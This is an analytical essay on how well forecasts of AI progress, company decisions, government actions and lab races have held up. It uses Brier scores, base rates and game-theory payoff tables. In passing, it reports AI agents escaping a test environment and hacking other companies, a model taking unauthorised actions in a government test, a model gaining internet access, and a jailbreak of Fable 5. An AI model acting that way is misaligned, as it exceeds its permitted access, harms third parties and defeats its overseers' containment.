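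The survey also included questions that depended on a company's judgment of its own products. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several categories, and respondents gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything, though three questions are too few to prove much. Epoch AI says the biggest miss, the 30% forecast, came mainly from misjudging the technology, because respondents doubted that models could give novices much help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

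*AI 2027*, a scenario describing AI development through 2027, makes more detailed predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a review by the scenario's creators, found that the world had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, although the graders doubted that anyone had completed a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

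The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and counting every prediction equally raises the average to 75%. Progress on coding *time horizons* (the length of the longest tasks that AI can usually complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person) was either 66% or 104% of the scenario's pace, because one of the original graphs contained an error. Still, the quantities that depended most directly on spending stayed close to predictions, as they had for Cotra.

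AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario, mainly because the graders now think AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they first assumed. When they wrote, a trial by METR had found that software developers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, while Anthropic's technical staff typically reported that AI doubled their coding speed. The trend is hard to extrapolate when people disagree about whether AI currently speeds up or slows down the work.

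### Revenue and mathematics

Forecasters did much worse on revenue. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach a yearly rate of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

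Forecasts were too low again the next year. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* gave its leading company only $38 billion in revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion. One of the scenario's graders said in a comment on Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of schedule than at the time of the grading.

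Revenue comes from many customers' choices, so in this case a trend in people's choices did mislead forecasters. Modeling the customers might not have worked better, though. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

The error was even larger for AI progress in mathematics, a question that involves hardly any strategic actors. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had scored 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

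Todd gives two reasons for his errors on benchmarks, both about how he extended trends. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also added where he should have multiplied. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year, adding gives 15% and then 20% for the next two years, while doubling gives 20% and then 40%. The 421 survey respondents had forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, months before Todd forecast 32% for a year later, so a better reading of the trend was available.

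Todd found that AI company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic about AI progress, and only by a little. What they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Anyone who discounted their claims because they profit from excitement about AI would have forecast badly. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public.

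### When choices stop following the trend

Spending has been predictable partly because several companies want more computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record has passed between companies, including Microsoft, Meta, and Anthropic and Amazon with a joint site. A forecaster could extrapolate the trend without knowing which company would hold the record next.

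Alexander expects the trend to continue even if investors lose confidence. In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, he guessed that Google would hire its rivals' researchers, buy their data centres cheaply and carry on a year or two behind schedule. If Google didn't, Meta, Amazon or Elon Musk might, and if they all gave up, China would get there two or three years late. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, earns so much on each one that it could cut prices to keep selling. Another commenter objected that nobody would then pay for new chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year would stop growing.

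Alexander's case for trusting the trend is itself social modeling. He argues in part that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, are "true believers" who would keep going when investors got nervous. A trend line alone doesn't show how large a shock the trend would survive.

The trend also increasingly depends on the decisions of a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They have paid for much of it from their own earnings, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. They would then have to cover the difference with savings or with money from lenders or shareholders.

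Growth has changed speed even without a crisis. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Someone who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have expected 36-fold growth, but the later rate gives about sixfold.

Political decisions can cause sharper breaks. An export ban can hold back one country while leaving the world total almost unchanged. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. American limits on chip sales to China are probably part of the reason. Forecasters could not have predicted those limits from past growth in Chinese computing power, and they cannot tell from current growth whether a president will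 lift them.

The effect of a halt to training depends largely on what else stops. In the worked example, a year in which every company stopped training, buying chips and improving algorithms would delay the milestone by a year. If companies stopped only the training runs, they could resume with more than eight times the effective compute and might still reach the milestone in about six years, though researchers would probably learn less in the meantime. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to matter much on this scale. Forecasting the effect of a longer halt would require knowing who would join it and what they would go on doing.

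Merging AI projects could speed up progress at first. If five equal companies pooled their chips, the largest possible training run would immediately grow fivefold, equal to about eight months of growth at tenfold a year. After that, a single board or government would decide how much to spend, without the rivalry that had kept the five companies spending.

A forecaster limited to trends would have handled much of the past few years well. It could have predicted the rise in spending and, with good data on algorithms, put human-level AI much earlier than 2053. It would also have avoided some mistakes that people made by trying to predict how others would react. Survey respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, some because they thought job losses and safety fears would alarm the public. The share had been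 about 0.4% and rose to only about 0.6%.

The same forecaster would have greatly underestimated revenue, and it would have had little basis for forecasting the Millennium problem, which had no series of earlier successes to extrapolate from. It also couldn't have known that OpenAI would drop persuasion from its risk categories in April 2025, which left one of the survey's questions without an answer. That did little harm in a survey, but a forecaster extending the trend would be just as unable to predict a government's decision to stop large training runs. No government has made such a decision since 2020, so forecasters can't be tested on one.

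## Forecasting a company and a government: two decisions of 2026

Two decisions in 2026 give some idea of how well anyone could forecast a halt to large training runs. In February Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In June the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

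Both decisions look more predictable now than they did beforehand, because people have since explained them at length. To test a forecaster fairly, we need to choose a question and a date before each decision, and provide only information that was public by that date.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and left ASL-4 largely undefined.

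The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A footnote in the October 2024 version widened the exception, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the promise was binding.

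Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures that it had yet to match. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

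Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left the company with a weak case for asking others to act. Washington had turned against regulation. And no company could meet the hardest requirements alone. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Another reason, which Williams and Freund mention, is that a company that must pause on reaching a threshold has an incentive not to admit reaching it.

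In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They still came to see the change as better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

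### What a forecaster could have said in mid-February

No public forecast seems to have given a probability that Anthropic would drop the commitment. The nearest was a play-money Manifold market, with 29 traders, on whether Anthropic's 2023 security commitments would make it stop building more powerful models for a month or longer. Traders put the chance at 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October. When a trader asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments, the market's creator said the market would resolve "no" unless the new ones were at least as strong. Traders would therefore have bet on "no" whether they expected Anthropic to meet its commitments on time or to abandon them.

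Williams and Freund wrote after the change that they had already thought a real pause unlikely. That is believable, but nobody can score their forecast without a number and a date.

A base rate was available. The reference class is Anthropic's own revisions of the policy, of which there had been three in 29 months, or about 1.24 a year. If revisions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 12 months is:

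1 − e^(−1.24) ≈ 71%

All three revisions had loosened a requirement, though they had also added requirements. In October 2024 Anthropic moved from testing its models every three months to every six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders.

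None of the three had removed the promise to pause. A standard way to estimate a probability from so few cases is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20% per revision. The chance that Anthropic would drop the promise within a year is then:

1 − e^(−1.24 × 0.2) ≈ 22%

That is a respectable forecast for something that happened nine days later, though the same method gives only about 2% for any one month.

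Incentive modeling would have given a much firmer answer to a slightly different question, which is whether Anthropic would stop for long while its competitors continued. Its revenue was growing about tenfold a year, and in February it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of around $380 billion, as Attack of the Fanboy reported. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone. A forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of a long unilateral pause below 5%. (Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan denies that the company gave in to the market, but the forecast doesn't depend on who is right about that.)

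But Anthropic could have avoided a long pause in at least four ways. It could have kept saying that its models had not clearly crossed a threshold, defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, used the exception in the footnote, or dropped the promise openly. A forecaster with no view on which it would choose would give each 25%, hardly better than the base rate. To do better, the forecaster would have needed to know whether a few people minded leaving in place a promise they didn't expect to keep. Those people include Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, and the chief executive and board members who had to approve it.

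How much this matters depends on who needs the forecast. A funder deciding whether to rely on companies to stop by themselves mainly needed to know that a long pause was unlikely, and could predict that from incentives alone. An advocate who planned to quote Anthropic's promise to Congress in March needed the harder forecast.

### How the government withdrew two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

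The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that it now needs a licence to export something. It usually makes such rules publicly, after asking for comments. Just Security noted that officials had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, they had never before used one to restrict access to an AI model.

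The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, to exclude all foreigners. It is also unclear whether answering a user's questions with a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the model.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known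 flaws that other public models could find.

Some people suspected another motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

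Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 30 June. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The company began restoring access on 1 July.

### Whether anyone could have seen the order coming

Several people had warned of something similar, but none gave a probability or a date. In April the forecasting company FutureSearch, in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), thought it increasingly likely that the government would get more involved and that safety would become a political issue. At the end of May the James Madison Institute warned that vetting models before release would give officials leverage over AI companies. On 8 June, Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* described an administration that governs by broad discretion and bypasses ordinary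 rules.

The most specific prediction concerned an executive order Donald Trump signed in early June, which set up voluntary testing of advanced models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author argued at the signing that the testing would be compulsory in practice, and claims that the Fable ban proved the author right. The prediction deserves some credit, but the government stopped Fable with export law, not through the testing programme. Much of the industry had expected the administration to leave it alone and found the change "sudden and unexpected", as PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) put it.

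Suppose someone had asked on 8 June whether the government would force a leading American model off the market by the end of the month. One reference class is earlier releases of major models. If there had been 40, all without a forced withdrawal, the same method of adding one success and one failure gives 1/42, or about 2%. Another is severe government action against Anthropic. There had been one such case in the 17 months since Trump took office, which suggests about 6% a month, or 4% for the rest of June. Either forecast would have scored badly on this question but could still have been a good forecast, since events with a 4% chance sometimes happen.

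The government could act without Congress, and it had little to lose politically by hurting a company it was already fighting. But it had promised not to interfere with the industry, and withdrawing a leading American model might help China. A careful forecaster might have raised the probability from 4% to 10%, but hardly any higher.

Knowing about particular people could have made the forecast worse. The president cancelled a ceremony to sign the executive order hours before it was due to start, after phone calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, Lawfare reported. He signed the order 12 days later, after officials had cut the period for government access before release from 90 days to 30. A forecaster might have concluded from this that Sacks would oppose government interference with a release, but he defended the ban.

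The public also didn't know the most important facts, that someone had reported a jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw Fable. An official who knew both on the morning of 12 June could have given a high probability without being especially good at forecasting. For Anthropic, the useful forecast was what officials would do if it refused, which is a case of influence modeling.

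### Forecasting how long the ban would last

As soon as the question became when access would return, people began making forecasts with probabilities. On the prediction market Polymarket, they bet real money on different dates.

| Forecast made | Event | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | US access restored by 15 June | 14% | No |
| 14 June | US access restored by 22 June | 56% | No |
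| 14 June | US access restored by 1 July | 76% | Yes |
| 16 June | Ban on foreign users lifted by 30 June | 49% | Yes |
| 24 June | US access restored by 30 June | 41% | No, by a day |
| 24 June | US access restored by 31 July | 91% | Yes |

The figures for 14 June come from Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). The later ones come from CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) and Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?*, which republish Polymarket's odds. Together, the six figures have a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Since all six concern the same event, this is much weaker evidence than six separate successes. Some of the markets were also tiny, and the one about foreign users had 93 traders.

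Incentives were more useful for forecasting the end of the ban than its beginning. On 15 June Rozenshtein wrote that both sides wanted to settle quickly, Anthropic for obvious reasons and the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. An official had told Axios that the model might have to stay locked down for a few weeks. The most obvious precedent suggested a longer ban, since the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label was still in force after four months, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). The same article doubted that the ban would last, but it assumed that Anthropic would challenge the ban in court, and Anthropic negotiated instead.

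The exact day remained hard to predict. According to Orrery, the odds on one Polymarket question, due to settle on 3 July, were about 24% on the afternoon of 30 June and 99% a day later. Traders had correctly expected a deal soon, but became less confident just before it came.

The June ban may be a poor precedent for the next one, because Anthropic has changed since then. FutureSearch points out that Anthropic has released later versions of Mythos only to vetted American organisations, so it could probably keep serving Americans if the government excluded foreigners again.

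The rules are still secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models the government's testing framework covers and who may read it. A forecaster therefore can't compare a new model with the criteria and has to predict what a few officials will find alarming, which takes more social modeling.

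### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after safety incidents involving its models. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Between these pauses, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a British government test and a second incident came to light (Nolan, 2026).

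A forecaster in July would have had almost no precedents, and a trend in computing power can't be used to predict when a company will stop using it for two weeks. By late September there were two precedents, both from that summer, so another pause was no longer a remote possibility.

Predicting a pause takes two forecasts. If the chance of a serious incident in the next three months was 30%, and the chance that the company would pause after one was 40%, the chance of such a pause was 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. The first probability depends mostly on how well the company contains its models, and the second depends on its incentives. A short pause does the company little harm and may reassure staff and governments. Neither company stopped altogether, and Anthropic soon resumed most of the work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized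 actions* (2026).

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but about half a year later it did pause. The February decision therefore did not prove that Anthropic would never stop training. The incentive argument applied to long pauses that would let competitors get ahead, not to a pause of a few weeks while OpenAI was also pausing.

### Sixty-nine graded predictions

Two decisions are too few to show whether governments are generally harder to predict than companies or technology. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has a longer record, having graded 69 of its own predictions, each for about a year ahead. It counted 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, which is a 57% success rate if a partial hit counts as half.

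By its own account, the State of AI Report has been better at predicting technology and the people who build it than at predicting dealmakers and governments. Its breakdown by topic covers the 59 predictions made up to 2024. The right-hand column adds the ten from 2025, using the verdicts in its *AI predictions for 2027*.

| Topic | Predictions from 2018–2024 | With those from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
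| Industry | 75% of 10 | 68% of 11 |
| Policy | 67% of 6 | 64% of 7 |
| Biology | 67% of 3 | 67% of 3 |
| Safety | 67% of 3 | 63% of 4 |
| Media | 67% of 3 | 50% of 5 |
| Research | 63% of 16 | 64% of 18 |
| Hardware | 44% of 8 | 44% of 8 |
| Geopolitics | 38% of 4 | 43% of 7 |
| Investment | 38% of 4 | 38% of 4 |

Two more predictions, on software tools and university courses, fall outside these topics. The table supports the claim about dealmakers, though with very few cases. It hardly supports the claim about governments, since the policy predictions did as well as the research ones. But the topics don't separate predictions about governments from the rest. One "geopolitics" hit was a research breakthrough at a Chinese lab, and one "policy" hit was that global AI governance would make little progress, which only required governments to go on as before.

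By a rough count, ten of the 69 predictions needed a government, court, politician or international body to do something new. One was a hit, five were partial hits and four were misses, a score of 35% if each partial hit counts as half. The hit was a prediction that American or British regulators would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. So the claim about governments looks right after all, at least for specific actions within a year.

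The comparison is still imperfect. Many of the ten predictions concerned unlikely events, such as the Supreme Court striking down an order by Trump against state AI laws. The creators gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether they considered such an event 20% or 80% likely. They also grade their own predictions, although they publish a reason for each verdict.

Many of the predictions that missed came true later. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. This took until about 2022. In 2019 it predicted that a major AI company would substantially change how it was governed, and a year later recorded "business as usual". A funder who can wait several years might have used either forecast, but a company planning next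 year's chip orders could not.

### The politics of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster technical progress than occurred. It also describes how the American government would deal with the leading AI company. In its April 2026 review, a year after the scenario appeared, FutureSearch compared these scenes with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Some of the resemblances are close. In the scenario, the Defense Department starts hiring the leading company directly in early 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The scenario also mentions a threat to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, and the Pentagon made such a threat to get Anthropic to remove safeguards. In the scenario's May 2027, the company sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" as possible whistleblowers. In February 2026,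 the government acted against a whole company known for its concern with safety. Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. A federal judge later blocked the label as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's opinions, but the two sides were still in court in June.

The scenario was less accurate about who would side with whom. Its government and leading company are close at first, which describes OpenAI better than Anthropic, since OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused. China plays a major part in the scenario, but FutureSearch saw little sign of this in the first year and counted that as evidence against the scenario.

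FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many of the scenario's details were right. It also chose which scenes to compare after the events had happened, and a long story contains enough scenes for some to resemble the news. FutureSearch had contributed to the scenario's timeline forecasts, although it had expected slower progress, partly because of government intervention. It would have been a better test to list the political predictions in April 2025, with a probability for each and a rule for what counted as a match.

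Even so, the scenario might have helped someone in June 2026. Both the scenario and the dispute over Fable connect a model's skill at hacking with the government's interest in controlling it. A reader who took this connection seriously would have expected officials to intervene at some point. But officials in the scenario mostly want the leading company's models for themselves, so that reader might have prepared for the government to take over Fable and been surprised when it told Anthropic to switch Fable off.

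## Forecasting a race: the 2026 calls for a slowdown

Forecasting that officials would switch off Fable required working out what one government wanted. A race is harder to forecast because each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do and on what it thinks the other expects of it. Forecasting a race seems to depend more on social modeling than forecasting anything else a safety planner might want to predict, though how much depends on what the racers stand to gain.

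### Two labs

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's decision. The numbers are a lab's payoffs from its own choice.

| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the other lab slows:

Value of slowing = 4p

Value of racing = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Slowing is better only if p is above one half. If both labs estimate p at 52%, slowing is worth 2.08 and racing 2.04, so both slow and each gets 4. If a rumour lowers both estimates to 48%, with no change in the chips, the algorithms or the dangers, slowing is worth 1.92 and racing 1.96, so both race and each gets 1.

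Even a rumour that isn't about anyone's wishes can lead a lab to race. Lab A may know that lab B would like to slow, but B will do so only if it expects A to slow as well. To forecast what B will do, A therefore has to forecast what B expects of A. Suppose A thinks there is a 55% chance that B expects it to slow, and plans to slow. Then news gets out that A has ordered more chips. A only wants them to serve customers, but it now thinks there is a 45% chance that B expects it to slow, so it races.

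Many people instead describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses this term. Raising the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5 turns the example into a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is always 1 more than slowing. In this game, a forecaster could use the labs' incentives alone to predict that both will race, whatever each believes about the other.

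So a forecaster has to know which game the labs are playing, and that depends partly on how dangerous the labs think a race is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the danger, however large, doesn't affect the labs' choices. A catastrophe would hurt a lab just as much if its rival caused it, so the harm cancels out when the lab compares winning with losing.

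That works only if somebody is going to race anyway. Suppose we subtract 10 from every outcome in the original table in which at least one lab races. A lab that is certain its rival will race still prefers racing (−9) to slowing (−10). But slowing is now better whenever the chance that the rival slows is above one in twelve, because both labs have so much to gain from avoiding the race. Better knowledge of the danger, which is largely technical knowledge, can therefore make up for a lack of trust. This partly supports Finnveden's hope that leaders who understood the risk of takeover would stop.

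The example also assumes that neither lab can react to the other. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the idea that racing is the best choice whatever opponents do, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Take the version where racing alone is worth 5, and suppose the rival would slow with probability 60% if it saw the first lab slow, and 20% if it saw it race. Slowing is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and racing is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. A forecaster needs influence modeling to estimate those two percentages, because they describe how one lab's move changes what the other does.

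### What models of races predict

The best-known model of an AI race is "Racing to the precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

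Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ. It would gain by doing so if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which is what it gets from letting the leader win. The leader therefore keeps only as much safety as it can without tempting the second team:

Winner's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

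With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 20%. A windfall clause, a promise by the winner to share its profits, could reduce enmity by making defeat less painful. Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, since the two best teams are then likely to be closer together.

The model's most surprising result is that information tends to increase the danger. A team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much safety to give up to get ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know how close the race is can expect a small cut in safety to improve its chances only slightly. A forecasting AI that told every lab where its rivals stood might therefore make a race more dangerous, which counts against the premise that better forecasts lead to better strategic decisions. But this result is about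 information on capabilities. In the two-lab example, a reliable forecast that the other lab will slow makes both better off. Forecasts of intentions might then be safer to share than forecasts of technical progress, although they require more social modeling.

*To regulate or not* (2019) qualifies this bleak picture with a model in which developers take many steps to reach the goal. Unsafe developers move faster and spend less, but risk losing their gains. If the goal is near, those who ignore safety tend to win. But individual developers' interests conflict with society's only under some conditions. When the risk is high enough, developers choose safety for their own sake, and when it is very low, society may also prefer speed. This is less reassuring about an AI takeover, because a takeover would hurt everyone, while in the model only the unsafe developer bears the risk.

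These models predict what players would do if they followed their payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested what people do. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's actions and the fear of falling behind. Willingness to take risks alone could not explain these choices, so a forecaster who knew only how cautious a player was would have missed much of what drove them. However, people playing for experimental rewards are in a very different position from executives with billions of dollars at stake.

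### From the July letter to the November proposals

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

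John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two labs that each privately want to slow down may race because their willingness to do so isn't common knowledge between them.

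OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-creator of *AI 2027*, became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI, largely because of the letter. But the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. That incident may have changed some people's minds, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from learning what colleagues and rivals thought.

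On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

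Four endorsements don't make it highly probable that four labs will slow. In the two-lab example, a lab that means to race gets 3 if the other slows and 1 if it doesn't, so it has a strong incentive to promise to slow. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) pointed out that it is hard to imagine companies holding back when they aren't sure about their competitors. Musk also had a business reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Letting in evaluators is better evidence than a post of support, because evaluators could catch a lab breaking its promise. Altman said OpenAI would let them in too.

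David Sacks, who had defended the Fable ban, replied that if the companies didn't want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objected to their request for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process that would replace product liability.

Sacks has a point if the labs are in the original two-lab example, where neither gains by breaking an agreement it expects the other to keep. If racing alone is worth 5, each would gain by cheating, and they need someone to enforce the agreement. The number of labs also matters. Six labs that mostly trust one another might still want a law if one racer is enough to spoil a slowdown. If a lab thinks each of the other five is independently 90% likely to slow, it should put the chance that all five will at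 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 85% each, the chance is 44%, and a lab that needs better than even odds would race.

The government chose self-regulation. On 29 September the companies signed the White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

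Two months later, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors. The government could also block dangerous training. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

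A forecaster who looked only at incentives could have predicted that no lab would stop for long by itself, but probably not that the heads of competing labs would publicly ask for limits on themselves. Those requests could matter a great deal if they lead to a law, but so far they have changed what people say about the race much more than its speed.

### The forecasts a planner would want

Suppose a safety planner has to choose in December 2026 between lobbying for Amodei's law, working on an agreement with China and preparing for a race that nobody slows. Several forecasts could affect the choice. The right-hand column gives the least social modeling that would probably produce a useful answer.

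| Forecast | Modeling needed |
|---|---|
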